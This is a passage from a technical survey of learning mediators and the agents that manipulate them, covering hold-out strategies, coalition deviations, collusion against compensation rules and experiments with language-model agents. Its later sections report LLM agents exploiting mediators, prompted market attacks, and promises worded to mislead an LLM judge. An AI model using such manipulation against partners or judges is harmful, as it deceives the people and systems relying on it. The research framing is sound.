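| Bottom | 0, −1 | −2, 1 | 2, 0 |

An agent that commits to a fixed strategy can earn at most 0 per round. It can earn more by playing Top for 500 rounds and then Bottom for 500. During the first half, the mediator learns to play Left, whose total payoff reaches 50. When the agent switches to Bottom, Left loses 1 per round, so after 50 more rounds Right has the best record, with a total of 0. Mid would now earn the mediator 1 per round, but its total is −450, so it doesn't catch up with Right until the end of the game. The mediator therefore plays Right for about 450 rounds, and the agent earns 2 in each, or about 900 in total.

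The mediator earns about 0 in total. Always playing Mid or always playing Right would also have earned about 0, so the mediator has no regret. It does have swap regret, which compares each option with the alternatives only over the rounds in which the learner chose that option. In the roughly 450 rounds when the mediator played Right, Mid would have earned it about 450 more.

If a learner keeps its swap regret low, no opponent can get more per round than its Stackelberg value in the long run, even by changing strategy halfway through. *Generalized Principal-Agent Problem with a Learning Agent* (Lin and Chen, 2024) extends this result from simple games to contracts and information design. It shows that any extra gain per round is at most proportional to the learner's swap regret per round. A designer can build a learner with low swap regret by applying a standard conversion to an ordinary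 no-regret method.

Low swap regret prevents the trick with Top and Bottom, but the agent can still commit to a strategy and let the mediator adapt to it. If the agent always refuses any payment below 0.8, a mediator that learns to pay 0.8 is responding optimally.

*Optimism as a Vulnerability* (2026) shows that a similar trick works on a learner that uses UCB, which picks the option with the highest optimistic estimate. The opponent first rewards one option to raise its average, then switches to a strategy against which that option is no longer the learner's best. The paper proves that this earns the opponent more than the best fixed commitment, but only for games that meet certain conditions.

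The protection that low swap regret gives also depends on the learner having no private information. *Robust Learning with Private Information* (Okumura, 2026) studies a buyer with a fixed private valuation who lets a learning algorithm make the purchases. A mediator that pays agents to cooperate could be in the same position if it has a secret limit on what it will pay.

Suppose the limit is either 0.2 or 0.4. A seller that knows the algorithm first asks for 0.3. The algorithm learns to buy if its limit is 0.4 and to refuse if it is 0.2, so the seller soon knows the limit. The seller then asks for slightly less than the limit for the rest of the game. Okumura proves that sellers can extract almost the entire surplus in this way from every algorithm with low ordinary regret, including those with low swap regret.

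His remedy combines a statistical test with a threat. The algorithm first explores in a way that doesn't depend on the buyer's valuation, then learns while checking whether the terms still look as they did at the start. If they change in a way that suggests the seller is adapting, the algorithm stops buying permanently. In the long run, the buyer does at least as well as it would if the seller had to commit to the terms that maximise the seller's expected revenue. If the terms are stable, the buyer learns at the best possible rate.

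A mediator that copied this remedy would have to treat changes in behaviour as suspicious. Agents that are still learning also change their behaviour, so the mediator might permanently stop dealing with agents that were not trying to exploit it.

### Tax gaming in the AI Economist

The results above are theorems about small games with a clever opponent. The AI Economist (Zheng, Trott and colleagues, 2020; developed further in 2022) provides some experimental evidence. In its simulation, workers collect materials, trade and build houses, while a planner sets the income tax and shares out the revenue. Both learn by reinforcement learning. The workers learned to lower their tax bills by alternating between periods of high and low income.

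This saves tax only if the rate on additional income falls at some point as income rises. Suppose the tax is 40% on the first 10 units of income in a period and 10% on anything above that. A worker that earns 10 in each of two periods pays 8 in total, while one that earns nothing in one period and 20 in the next pays 5.

Alternating incomes would save the same amount under a fixed tax scale, so it exploits the tax rule and not the planner's learning. A worker that manipulated the planner would change its income now to get a better scale later, even if this cost it money at first. Showing that workers do this would require comparing how they behave when the planner is still learning and when it has stopped.

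### Slower updates

A mediator can discourage agents from holding out by reacting more slowly. In the first example, ignoring the end of the game, suppose the agent discounts future payoffs by a factor γ per round. When the mediator offers 0.3, the agent can earn 0.1 per round immediately or wait ten rounds and then earn 0.2 per round. Waiting is worthwhile only if γ¹⁰ is above 1/2, or γ above about 0.933. If the mediator waited for a hundred refusals before each increase, γ would have to be above 0.993.

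This defence delays cooperation even when agents are honest. An agent that accepts 0.3 would start cooperating after 300 rounds instead of 30.

Haghtalab, Lykouris and colleagues (2022), in *Learning in Stackelberg Games with Non-myopic Agents*, work out how long the delay has to be in general. Suppose the mediator doesn't use anything an agent does until *D* rounds later. If payoffs lie between 0 and 1, everything the agent can earn from then on is worth at most γᴰ/(1 − γ) to it now. The agent will therefore never give up more than this amount in a round to mislead the mediator. To keep the amount below ε, the mediator needs a delay of

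D = H ln(H/ε), where H = 1/(1 − γ)

H is roughly the number of rounds the agent looks ahead. The delays for ε = 0.1, rounded up to whole rounds, are as follows.

| γ | Rounds the agent looks ahead | Delay needed |
|---|---|---|
| 0.9 | 10 | 47 |
| 0.99 | 100 | 691 |
| 0.999 | 1,000 | 9,211 |

The discount factor can represent impatience or the chance that the agent will leave the game. An agent that neither discounts the future nor expects to leave would wait out any delay if enough rounds remain afterwards.

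Delay doesn't make agents completely honest either. An agent may still choose any action within ε of its best one, so the mediator's learning method has to tolerate false responses. This is easy in some games because a small lie has only a small effect. In security games like the ranger's, an attacker that is nearly indifferent between two targets may lose little by naming the wrong one, but the defender's payoff can change abruptly as a result.

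The simplest way to add a delay is to run *D* copies of the learning method in rotation, each of which learns only from its own rounds. This can multiply the mediator's regret by *D*. Haghtalab and colleagues do better by collecting responses in batches and updating the policy between batches. For a seller that sets prices without knowing demand, over *T* rounds against a buyer that looks *H* rounds ahead, the regret is about √*T* + *H*, ignoring constants and logarithmic factors. With a million rounds and *H* = 100, the buyer's patience adds only about 100 to a regret of 1,000. In other games, including general games with a finite number of actions, *H* still multiplies the regret.

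These bounds assume that the mediator knows γ. For security games and price setting, Haghtalab and colleagues also give methods that try several delays in parallel, but the regret of these methods grows in proportion to H. Any delay also slows the correction of the mediator's own policy errors.

### Who leads

Update speed also determines who leads and who follows. *Who Leads and Who Follows in Strategic Classification?* (2021) studies a decision-maker that classifies agents who adapt to its rule over time. If the decision-maker updates slowly, the agents have time to settle on a best response to each rule, so the decision-maker leads. If it updates much faster than the agents adapt, it is always responding to their current behavior, so the agents lead. The paper shows that, under natural assumptions, simple learning rules can lead to either side's preferred equilibrium.

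The patient agent in the first example leads because it never changes its plan, while the mediator changes its offer every ten rounds. A slow mediator can regain the lead only if the agents adapt faster than it does, so an agent willing to wait even longer can keep the lead.

The 2021 paper finds that in some simple learning problems, both the mediator and the agents do better when the agents lead. A designer should therefore compare the equilibrium where the mediator leads with the one where the agents lead before slowing down the mediator's updates.

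### Reducing one agent's influence

A mediator that deals with many similar agents can set each one's offer according to how the others responded. GemNet similarly calculates each bidder's menu from the other bidders' bids. An agent then gains nothing by holding out, because its refusals don't affect its own offer. But the mediator doesn't use an agent's own responses, which are the most relevant evidence about it, so an agent with unusually high costs will get an offer that is too low and won't cooperate. Methods based on differential privacy limit each agent's influence without removing it entirely.

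Competition can also make holding out unprofitable. *Robust Performance Incentivizing Algorithms for Multi-Armed Bandits with Strategic Agents* (Esmaeili, Shin and Slivkins, 2023) studies a platform that gives each task to one of several workers. Workers want as many tasks as possible but prefer to put in little effort, and they can deliberately hand in poor work. The platform observes only the quality of the work it receives.

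They identify a class of learning methods, including UCB, under which, in the long run, it is an equilibrium for the best workers to do their best work every time. A single opponent who controls the rewards for every option can easily exploit UCB, but here each worker controls only the quality of its own work and loses tasks to the others if that quality drops.

The basic result requires at least two workers that can reach the highest quality, and everyone must know what that quality is. If nobody knows it, the platform can combine these methods with an auction. The workers must also be unable to see who gets the other tasks, since that information could help them collude. If some workers behave irrationally, the platform still gets roughly the average quality of the best honest worker, as long as at least one worker is honest.

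Competition of this kind helps only when one agent can replace another. In the public good game that Ivanov and colleagues used, the mediator's goal is for every agent to contribute, so no other agent can replace one that refuses.

### Fixed rules

Agents have no reason to mislead a mediator that has stopped learning. The designer can still learn about agents beforehand, preferably from a trial group that will never use the finished mediator and so has nothing to gain by manipulating what the designer learns. But a fixed mediator can't adapt to the agents it later guides.

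Extending the first example shows how much the mediator might lose this way. Suppose cooperation is worth 1 per round to the mediator and costs an agent either 0.2 or 0.5, with equal probability. If offers are multiples of 0.1, the best fixed offer is 0.6, which every agent accepts immediately. The learning mediator uses the same procedure as before, with a maximum offer of 0.8.

| Mediator | Agents | Mediator's average total over 1,000 rounds |
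|---|---|---|
| Learns | Accept the first offer above their cost | 528 |
| Always offers 0.6 | Accept immediately | 400 |
| Learns | Wait for 0.8 | 184 |

Compared with making the fixed offer, learning gains the mediator 128 if all agents are honest and loses it 216 if all of them hold out. The fixed offer is therefore better once more than about 37% of agents hold out. This calculation assumes that agents believe the offer will stay fixed. If they suspect that the designer will give in after enough refusals, they have the same reason to hold out as before.

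## Deviations by groups of agents

The measures and constraints used so far mostly consider one deviating agent at a time. Two agents acting together can sometimes gain where neither could alone. *Coalitions and Mediators in Multiagent Games* gives an example that it credits to the economists Bernheim, Peleg and Whinston. Agents 1 and 2 each choose Left or Right, and agent 3 chooses Up or Down. The table lists the payoffs to agents 1, 2 and 3 in that order.

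| Agents 1 and 2 | Agent 3 chooses Up | Agent 3 chooses Down |
|---|---|---|
| Both choose Left | 1, 1, −5 | −1, −1, 5 |
| Both choose Right | 0, 0, 10 | −2, −2, 0 |
| One chooses each | −5, −5, 0 | −5, −5, 0 |

A mediator that maximises the total payoff chooses Right for agents 1 and 2 and Up for agent 3. No agent gains by deviating alone, since agent 1 or 2 would drop from 0 to −5 and agent 3 already has the highest payoff in the game. But if agents 1 and 2 both switch to Left, each gets 1 instead of 0, and agent 3 loses 15.

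Robert Aumann defined a strong equilibrium in 1959 as an outcome from which no group of agents can deviate together so that every member gains. *Communication games, sequential equilibrium, and mediators* (2023) uses a weaker standard, calling an equilibrium k-resilient if no group of at most *k* agents can gain by a coordinated deviation. A Nash equilibrium is the case *k* = 1. *Lower Bounds on Implementing Robust and Resilient Mediators* (2007) defends limiting the group size on the ground that large groups are hard to coordinate.

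A strong equilibrium must also withstand deals that the members themselves would break. In the game of chicken, two drivers who obey the recommending mediator average 5 each. They would get 6 each if they both always swerved, so obeying is not a strong equilibrium. But each driver could then get 7 by daring while the other swerved. As Moreno and Wooders (1996) explain, Bernheim, Peleg and Whinston therefore proposed coalition-proof equilibrium, which disregards a deviation if some of the deviators would then abandon it. The deal between agents 1 and 2 still counts as a threat under this definition, because either of them would get −5 by going back to Right alone.

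This weaker standard is safe only if agents can't make binding agreements. If they can, two drivers could let a second mediator choose their moves. It would swerve for both if both committed to it, and dare for a driver who committed alone. Neither driver would then gain by leaving the second mediator, and both would have left the first.

### Strong mediated equilibrium

A mediator is a strong mediated equilibrium if unanimous commitment to it is a strong equilibrium of the larger game. In the three-agent example, the mediator only needs the right policy for agent 3 when agents 1 and 2 both stay out. If it chooses Down for agent 3, the best agents 1 and 2 can do is −1 each, so they prefer to commit and get 0.

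The mediator that Davis and colleagues describe for the slow and fast machines also deters groups from leaving. With four jobs, if all four agents commit, each has a one-in-four chance of the slow machine and an expected delay of slightly over 0.25. If three leave and the mediator sends the remaining job to the fast machine, the three can all use the fast machine and wait 1 unit each, or put one of their jobs on the slow machine, where it waits slightly more than 1. Either way, their combined delay is at least 1, compared with about 0.75 if they had stayed, so they would lose even if they could compensate one another.

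Monderer and Tennenholtz showed that every symmetric game has a mediated equilibrium with the highest possible total payoff. Davis and colleagues note that this result is a special case of a theorem about groups. The mediator picks at random among the best outcomes, so every agent expects the same share. It must then deter groups from leaving, and whether it can do so may depend on their size. The following argument, which is not taken from either paper, gives a sufficient condition.

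Let V be the highest total payoff for *n* agents, so that each expects V/n by committing. If a group of *g* agents leaves, where *g* divides *n*, the mediator has a policy for the remaining agents that holds the group's average to V/n. Otherwise, by the minimax theorem for zero-sum games, the group would have a joint strategy that averages more than V/n whatever the others do. If all *n* agents were split into groups of *g* and every group used that strategy, the total would exceed V, which is impossible. So no group of that size gains by leaving, even if its members share their payoffs.

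With twelve agents, this covers every group of up to four. When *g* does not divide *n*, deterrence can fail. Suppose three agents each choose red or blue, and those who chose the more popular colour split a prize of 6. If all three commit, each gets 2. If two leave, they can use the mediator's published rule to find the colour it is less likely to choose for the third agent, and both choose that colour. They get 3 each at least half the time and 2 each otherwise, so each averages at least 2.5.

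A mediator that sees the pair's choice before it moves can copy their colour, which brings them back to 2 each. In *Routing Mediators*, Rozenfeld and Tennenholtz study how much such information helps. Their main result is that, in a very wide class of games, a natural class of mediators can reach fair and efficient outcomes that are stable against deviations by groups. Their later paper on group dominant strategies describes one such class of games, in which agents that choose the same action get the same payoff. The colour game belongs to this class. The later paper assumes that the mediator sees every action.

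A mediator's ability to see every action has a drawback if it must then act in its members' best interests. Rozenfeld and Tennenholtz show this with a version of chicken. If one driver dares and the other swerves, the first gets 1 and the second gets −1. Both get 0 if both swerve and −10 if both dare. A driver who dares without using the mediator gets 1, because the mediator will swerve for the other driver to avoid a crash. No outcome gives both drivers 1, so at least one always has a reason not to use the mediator. The mediator could deter this only by threatening a crash that would hurt the driver who trusted it.

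### Why learned mediators fall short

Ordinary training would probably not find the policy that protects agent 3 in the first example. Suppose agents 1 and 2 learn separately and each commits 95% of the time. When agent 1 does not commit, agent 2 usually has, and the mediator chooses Right for agent 2. Agent 1 therefore learns to choose Right as well, and agent 2 learns the same. In the 0.25% of rounds when neither commits, both choose Right, and the mediator's best move for agent 3 is Up, which yields 10. The mediator therefore learns Up, and if agents 1 and 2 agree not to commit and to choose Left, they get 1 each.

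The agents would keep benefiting from the deal only if the mediator were frozen, because one that kept learning would eventually switch to Down. Each agent's exploitability on its own is zero, so a test with one deviating agent would not detect the problem.

The definition of exploitability extends to a group S whose members can share their gains:

e_S(μ) = maxₓ Σᵢ∈S [ uᵢ(μ, x, d₋S) − uᵢ(μ, d) ]

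Here *x* ranges over the group's joint strategies, and d₋S means that everyone outside the group behaves as intended. For agents 1 and 2 against the frozen mediator, the value is 2. If members cannot share their gains, the relevant figure is the smallest gain of any member, because the member who gains least also has to agree to the plan.

Ivanov and colleagues left strong mediated equilibria to future work because the number of possible groups roughly doubles with every added agent. A designer who followed the advice to limit group size would have far fewer groups to consider, since ten agents form only 45 pairs and twenty-five form 300.

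For each pair, training could add a constraint that the two members earn at least as much in total inside the coalition as they would outside it. But the critic would have to estimate accurately what the pair could earn outside. In the three-agent example, it was trained only on uncoordinated absences, in which agents 1 and 2 each got 0, so the constraint would appear to hold. To find the profitable deal, the designer needs a single learner that controls both agents and maximises their combined reward. This is again a single-agent learning problem, so the test for a frozen mediator also works for pairs, though with ten agents it requires 45 searches instead of ten.

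The constraints that deter single agents from deviating sometimes deter groups as well. In the public good game with ten agents and a multiplier of 2, the mediator can contribute for each member of a nine-agent coalition with probability at most 5/9, so each member gets at most 0.8 × 5/9, or about 0.44. If two agents leave together and the encouragement constraint holds exactly for the remaining eight, each outsider drops from 1 to at most the 0.44 it would get by joining. Larger groups do not gain by leaving either. Even if nine left and all contributed, they would get only 0.8 each. This protection depends on the game's structure, in which each further absence makes cooperation less likely and outsiders gain little by coordinating.

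Many games have no strong equilibrium, so a designer may have to accept some incentive for groups to deviate. Liu, Farina and Ozdaglar (2026), in *Computing Equilibrium beyond Unilateral Deviation*, propose minimising that incentive instead of requiring it to be zero.

### Sharing the compensation

Payments also create an opportunity for collusion. Zhang and colleagues propose a steering rule that pays an agent a small bonus α for playing its part in the target, plus 1 in compensation whenever another agent deviates. Two agents can arrange for one of them to deviate so that the other collects the compensation.

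The calculation below is not in their paper. Suppose two agents each choose A or B. They get 0.2 each if both choose A, 0.1 each if both choose B, and nothing if their choices differ. The mediator sets α to 0.1 and aims to have both choose A, which is an equilibrium.

| Choices | Pair's payoff from the game | Mediator's payments | Pair's total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Both A | 0.4 | 0.2 | 0.6 |
| One A, one B | 0 | 1.1 | 1.1 |
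| Both B | 0.2 | 0 | 0.2 |

If one agent always chooses B and the other collects the compensation, they can split 1.1 between them. Each then gets 0.55 per round instead of the 0.3 it would get by obeying. They don't need a way to transfer money, because they can take turns choosing B.

Over a million rounds, the mediator pays 1.1 million, compared with the 200,000 it would pay at this bonus if both agents obeyed. The rule uses a smaller bonus in longer games, which is meant to make the average payment vanish. But a smaller bonus makes collusion more attractive, because the pair gains 0.6 − α per round, and the mediator still pays more than 1 per round.

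This doesn't contradict the theorem, because the agent that always chooses B adds 0.3 to its regret in every round. If regret may not exceed 1,000 over a million rounds, the pair can collude for only about 3,300 of them, which earns it roughly 1,700 in total.

But the theorem's measure of regret excludes payments between agents. Suppose the obedient agent promises to pay its partner 0.55 for every round in which the partner chooses B. If the partner is a learning program that counts all its income, it will earn 0.55 from B and 0.3 from A, so it will learn to choose B. It will then have no regret when the promised payments are counted, while the mediator pays compensation every time.

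Collusion is not profitable in every game. In the stag hunt, two hunters who obey get 2.2 in total with the same bonus. If one chooses hare, they get 0.7 from the game and 1.1 from the mediator, or 1.8. The temptation is greatest when the target yields little and the group is large, since a single deviation triggers compensation for everybody else. Suppose *n* agents each get *w* at the target and nothing from the game after a deviation. Colluding pays if

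w < (n − 1 − α)/n

With α = 0.1, the threshold is 0.45 for two agents and 0.89 for ten. Ten agents that each get 0.2 at the target would together earn 3 per round by obeying and 9.9 by having one deviate.

The methods for games with several moves are more vulnerable to group deviations because they need larger compensation. Under Yorulmaz and Başar's Learn-Compute-Steer, the compensation is about 90 for two agents and a million rounds, so two agents that took turns disobeying would average about 45 each per round.

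An earlier theorem by Rozenfeld and Tennenholtz does not rule out such collusion, because it counts a group's deviation only if every member gains directly from it. They prove that promises of payment can protect an outcome against groups at zero cost exactly when the outcome is already a strong equilibrium. After such promises, no group has a joint move that makes every member better off, whatever the other agents do. Their proof uses payments of the same form as the steering rule, with a large sum for each agent that plays its part when someone else does not. In the example, both agents choosing A is a strong equilibrium, since no outcome gives either of them more than 0.2. But the agent that chooses B gets 0, so their definition ignores a deal that benefits both agents once they can share the gains or take turns.

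A mediator that knows the payoffs can offer less. In the example, compensation of 0.1 on top of the bonus is enough to keep an agent at A when the other chooses B. A pair that colluded would then get 0.2 per round instead of 0.6. The rule that Zhang and colleagues analyse pays ten times as much because it relies only on the range of possible payoffs. But if the mediator has to learn the payoffs from the agents' behaviour, the agents have a reason to exaggerate how attractive B is, because that would raise the compensation.

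The mediator could also stop compensating after a fixed number of deviations, which would cap its losses. But an honest agent whose partner kept deviating would then lose its reason to obey.

### Advice that hardly depends on any one agent

In the payment example, adding agents makes collusion more lucrative. But a mediator that only gives advice can benefit from having many agents, because one agent among thousands need not have much influence on the advice the others receive. *Robust Mediators in Large Games* applies this idea to games in which any agent's action changes any other agent's payoff by at most a small amount λ, typically around 1/*n*. The standard example is traffic, where each driver tells an app their destination and the app suggests a route.

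The obvious app would collect the reports, compute an equilibrium and tell each driver its part. This can fail even with many drivers, since one driver's false report may make the app settle on an entirely different equilibrium. The paper prevents such jumps with a condition called joint differential privacy. For every agent *i*, any two reports *r* and *r′* that it might send (staying out counts as a report), and any set B of possible advice to the other agents,

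Pr[advice to the others is in B, given r] ≤ e^ε × Pr[advice to the others is in B, given r′] + δ

The reports of the others are the same on both sides. When ε and δ are small, agent *i* can hardly change the advice anyone else receives. Ordinary differential privacy would also limit how much agent *i*'s own advice could depend on its report, which would make that advice useless, since good directions have to depend on where the driver is going.

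For traffic and similar congestion games, the mediator meets the condition by simulating drivers who repeatedly switch to their best route. It shows them only noisy counts of how many others use each road, which hides any one driver's influence. Each driver has little effect on the others, so no driver has to switch often, and this limits how much noise the mediator needs.

The theorem then bounds what an agent can gain by lying, staying out or disobeying. Suppose that, with probability at least 1 − β, the mediator finds an outcome in which no agent could gain more than η by changing its action. If payoffs lie between 0 and U, an agent that deviates alone gains at most

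η + U(ε + β + δ)

For congestion games, the paper shows that this bound shrinks roughly as n^(−1/4), so multiplying the number of drivers by sixteen roughly halves it. The agents don't need to know how the others' destinations are distributed.

The theorem covers one deviating agent, but its assumptions also imply a bound for groups. The derivation here is not the paper's. If *g* agents change their reports one after another, each change multiplies the probabilities of the advice to outsiders by at most e^ε, so together they multiply them by at most e^(gε), apart from the small terms in δ. The members can also coordinate their actions, but in a large game each partner adds at most λ to a member's payoff. Following the same steps as the original proof, each member gains at most

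η + (g − 1)λ + U(gε + β + gδ)

For *g* = 1 this is the published bound. The table uses illustrative values for a game with 10,000 agents: U = 1, η = 0.01, λ = 0.0001, ε = 0.01, β = 0.001 and δ = 0.

| Size of the group | Largest factor by which it can change outsiders' probabilities | Limit on each member's gain |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1.01 | 0.021 |
| 10 | 1.11 | 0.112 |
| 50 | 1.65 | 0.516 |
| 100 | 2.72 | none (the formula exceeds 1) |

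Nearly all of the weakening comes from the group's influence on the advice. Coordinated driving adds less than 0.01 to the limit even for a group of 100. Because the formula limits every member's gain, it also limits the average, so the group cannot get around it by sharing gains. But the formula protects only against small groups. If ε shrinks like n^(−1/4), the mediator needs sixteen times as many agents to tolerate a group twice as large. One person who ran the app on fifty phones would count as a group of fifty.

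The group bound also requires the mediator to compute an approximate Nash equilibrium, which it does for congestion games. For other large games, the paper computes a correlated equilibrium and assumes that the mediator can verify the information agents give it. In a correlated equilibrium, an agent's obedience can depend on not knowing what the others were told, so agents that compare their advice could gain by disobeying it. In chicken, for example, a driver told to swerve would gain by driving straight if it learned that the other driver had also been told to swerve.

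## Mediators among language-model agents

Most of the agents in the experiments so far began with no knowledge of the game and learned by trial and error that committing benefited them. A language model can read a mediator's rule before it plays, and can also write one. Tewolde, Zhang and colleagues (2026) had language models do both in *CoopEval*, which they believe is the first test of mediation with such agents.

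### Proposing, voting and committing

Before each game, every agent proposes a mediator. Each proposal lists, for each possible number of committed agents, the one action the mediator will play for all of them. The mediator sees how many agents have committed but not what the others are doing. The agents then vote for every proposal they approve of, and the one with the most approvals wins, with ties broken at random. Finally, the agents are told the winning proposal and play the game once, with "commit" as an extra action.

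Tewolde and colleagues tested six models: Claude Sonnet 4.5, GPT-5.2, GPT-4o, Qwen3-30B, and Gemini 3 Flash with and without reasoning. They instructed each model to maximise its own points and hid the names of the games. Every combination of models played each game three times.

Two of the four games are a prisoner's dilemma and a public good game with three agents and a multiplier of 1.5. In the traveller's dilemma, two sellers each name a price from 2 to 5. If the prices match, each seller gets that price. Otherwise the cheaper seller gets its own price plus 2, and the other gets the cheaper price minus 2. Each seller wants to undercut the other slightly, so the only equilibrium is for both to name 2. In the trust game, one agent decides whether to invest with a second, and the second decides at the same time whether to share the returns. Both get 10 if the first invests and the second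 shares, but the second can get 20 by keeping everything, which leaves the first with nothing.

The table gives average payoffs per agent. The last column shows how far the agents closed the payoff gap between universal defection and full cooperation when they had a mediator.

| Game | Everyone defects | Everyone cooperates | Average without a mediator | Average with a mediator | Share of the gap closed |
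|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Prisoner's dilemma | 1 | 2 | 1.10 | 1.83 | 83% |
| Public good | 1 | 1.5 | 1.02 | 1.24 | 47% |
| Traveller's dilemma | 2 | 5 | 2.19 | 4.00 | 67% |
| Trust game | 4 | 10 | 4.56 | 8.83 | 81% |

In the first two games, each act of cooperation adds the same amount to the total payoff, so the share of the gap closed equals the cooperation rate. Mediation raised that rate from about 10% to 83% in the prisoner's dilemma and from about 3% to 47% in the public good game.

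Across all four games, mediation closed 70% of the gap. Repeating the game with the same partner closed 59%, and showing agents their new partners' past behaviour closed 23% to 32%, depending on how much history they saw. Contracts, in which agents agree to pay one another based on their actions, closed the most, at 80%.

### Agents that misjudged the mediator

GPT-4o and Qwen3-30B often failed to commit to the winning mediator. GPT-4o sometimes identified committing as its dominant action but then randomised to "stay unpredictable". These failures do the most damage in the public good game, where one missing agent out of three is enough to stop a well-designed mediator from contributing. If models are drawn at random, 44% of pairs include neither GPT-4o nor Qwen3-30B, compared with 30% of groups of three.

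Other agents profited from such mistakes. In the prisoner's dilemma with a mediator, Claude averaged 2.08, more than the 2 it would get from full cooperation. That is possible only if some partners cooperated while Claude, or the mediator acting for it, defected.

Tewolde and colleagues also simulated a population in which models that earn more become more common. After 1,000 steps, mediation closed the whole gap in all four games, and its disadvantage compared with contracts disappeared. They take this as a sign that the mechanisms are robust against strong models. But the simulation changes only the mix of six models, none of which learns to play differently. It shows that cooperation survives when users drop the weaker models, but doesn't test whether it would survive an agent trained to exploit the mediator. Tewolde and colleagues leave purpose-built agents, such as fine-tuned ones, to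 future work.

Contracts carry a different risk, which is that an agent may agree to terms that leave it worse off than having no contract. In the public good game with contracts, Claude averaged 0.85, less than the 1 it would get if nobody contributed, while Qwen3-30B averaged 1.78. Claude's results varied widely, but an average below 1 means that it sometimes agreed to such terms. Tewolde and colleagues describe Claude as sometimes "overly nice".

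### Checking a written rule

These mediators consist of two or three lines that anyone can check before committing, whereas a neural network's behaviour has to be estimated from samples. They also follow their rules exactly, so they have no policy error. Their weakness is that the proposer can get the incentives wrong.

Tewolde and colleagues print two mediators for two-player games among their sample prompts. Both cooperate when both agents commit, and they differ only in what they do for an agent that commits alone. With the prisoner's dilemma payoffs, an agent whose partner has committed faces these options:

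| Mediator's move for a lone committed agent | Payoff from committing | Best payoff from staying out |
|---|---|---|
| Defect | 2 | 1 |
| Cooperate | 2 | 3 |

The first mediator follows the standard rule for the prisoner's dilemma and satisfies the incentive-compatibility and encouragement constraints, with a margin of 1.

The second mediator violates both constraints, because with only two agents each constraint reduces to the comparison in the table. An agent gains 1 by staying out and defecting, and the partner that committed to the mediator gets 0 instead of 2. Committing to this mediator is equivalent to cooperating unconditionally, so it does not solve the dilemma.

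These are illustrations, so they don't show how often agents chose a bad mediator. But Tewolde and colleagues did check how often full commitment followed by cooperation was a Nash equilibrium under the proposals. This was true of 80% to 89% of proposals in the prisoner's dilemma and the trust game. The rate was about 22% lower in the traveller's dilemma and the public good game. GPT-4o's proposals often failed in both of these games, while Qwen3-30B's often failed in the traveller's dilemma and GPT-5.2's in the public good game.

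The public good failures are surprising because the right rule is simple. The mediator should not contribute when only two agents join. With a multiplier of 1.5, each member of the pair gets 1 whether or not the mediator contributes for them. If it does contribute, the third agent gets 2 by staying out and only 1.5 by joining. In the version that Ivanov and colleagues used, a pair did benefit from contributing, so the mediator had to balance that benefit against the risk of free riding.

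The traveller's dilemma leaves the proposer more choice. Two agents that commit get 5 each if the mediator names the highest price for both. If one stays out, its best payoff depends on the price that the mediator names for the other:

| Price for a lone committed agent | Best payoff from staying out |
|---|---|
| 5 | 6 |
| 4 | 5 |
| 3 | 4 |
| 2 | 2 |

A price of 5 encourages exploitation, and a price of 4 leaves the agent indifferent. A price of 2 gives the largest margin and also best protects the lone agent against a partner that names 2. But no mediator of this kind can make committing the best choice regardless of what the other agent does, because the best reply to a price of 5 is 4 and the best reply to 4 is 3, and the mediator has to name the same price against both.

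The vote lets agents reject bad rules. At least one proposed mediator won everyone's approval 70% to 90% of the time, except in the public good game. But an agent could propose a flawed rule on purpose, hoping that a weaker model would approve it and commit. The analysis of the models' written reasoning covers only the final choice of action, so it can't show whether any model tried this.

Language models can exploit a flawed rule if it is simple enough. *Do Matching Mechanisms Work with LLM Agents?* (2026) tested rules that match agents with partners according to the preferences they report. Under the Boston mechanism, which can reward lying, agents that often misreported their preferences tended to get a partner they liked at least as much as the one they would have got by reporting honestly, sometimes at the expense of others. Under a more complex rule that can also be manipulated, lying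 often left them worse off. A complicated mediator might therefore be harder for such agents to exploit, though honest agents would also have more trouble checking it.

### Agents prompted to attack a market

*Formal Mechanisms for Market Stability in Self-Interested Agent Societies* comes closest to testing a mediator against language models told to attack. Eighteen agents, all running on DeepSeek-V3, produce and trade three goods. Each agent can make only one good, at a cost of 1 per unit, and benefits only from the other two, which are worth 3 per unit. Each side therefore gains 2 from a one-for-one swap. But either side can take the other's good and deliver nothing. The victim then loses 1, while the cheat gains 3 and still has its own unit to trade with someone else.

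As in CoopEval, the agents propose mediators and vote on them, and the simulation software carries out the winning proposal. In the first phase, attackers with fixed behaviour entered the market in growing numbers, up to 16. Mediation held up best among eight arrangements, which included reputation scores, contracts and fines. In the second phase, language models played the attackers, and the researchers revised the attackers' instructions through six versions to make the attacks more effective. The strongest version reduced the honest agents' utility by 13.3%, but the market did not collapse.

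The paper calls mediation robust on this evidence, but its definition requires only that honest agents' utility stay positive under attack, so a mechanism could lose most of its benefit and still qualify. Six versions of a prompt are a narrow search compared with the millions of steps used to train exploiters in other games, so 13.3% is a lower bound on the possible damage. The figure measures only what honest agents lost and doesn't show whether the attackers profited, so the attack may have been sabotage that no self-interested agent would choose.

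As of October 2026, no published study appears to have trained language-model agents to exploit a mediator, whether a written rule or a language model. The closest evidence on language-model mediators is a small model that learned to exploit a frozen GPT-OSS-120B when dividing coins, but GPT-OSS-120B was a rival player rather than a mediator.

### Rules that need interpreting

A mediator written in ordinary language is harder to check. In *Commitment To Cooperation With Self-Negotiated Contracts*, Wyse, Bustos and colleagues (2026) had pairs of language models cross a small board of coloured squares. Each square costs a chip of its colour, and neither player starts with any chips of the other's colour, so the two often need to pay for each other's moves. In one version, software enforces the players' agreement as a list of squares and payments. In another, the agreement remains a conversation,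 and a separate language model rereads it each turn to decide whether it covers the proposed move.

Wyse and colleagues found that contracts could produce more cooperation than ordinary trading, and that the judge was highly accurate. However, players can check the list in advance but have to predict how the judge will read the conversation. A player could word a promise so that its partner thinks it generous but the judge reads it narrowly. Each model played only against a copy of itself, so the experiments give little idea of how the judge would handle a partner trained to word promises this way.

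Other researchers use "mediator" for a language model that helps people or agents settle a dispute by talking. *ProMediConv* (2026) is a benchmark for such models in legal disputes. In *SoCRATES* (2026), language models play the disputing parties, and the mediator may speak between their turns and has to infer from the dialogue what they are not telling it. Such a mediator cannot act for the parties or pay them, but a party could still mislead it to get a more favourable suggestion.

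### A language model that sets taxes

The written mediators in CoopEval never change after the vote. *LLM Economist* (Karten, Li and colleagues, 2025) studied a planner that keeps revising its policy. The planner sets income tax rates for 100 simulated workers, and all of them run on Llama-3.1-8B, a small openly available model. Each worker has a fixed skill level, drawn to match US census data, and chooses how many hours to work. The planner divides the tax revenue equally among the workers.

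The planner learns from its prompt, which lists past tax schedules and the welfare that followed, while its neural network stays fixed. At the start of each "tax year", it can move each rate by up to 20 percentage points. It measures welfare as the sum of the workers' utilities, each divided by that worker's income, so low earners count for more.

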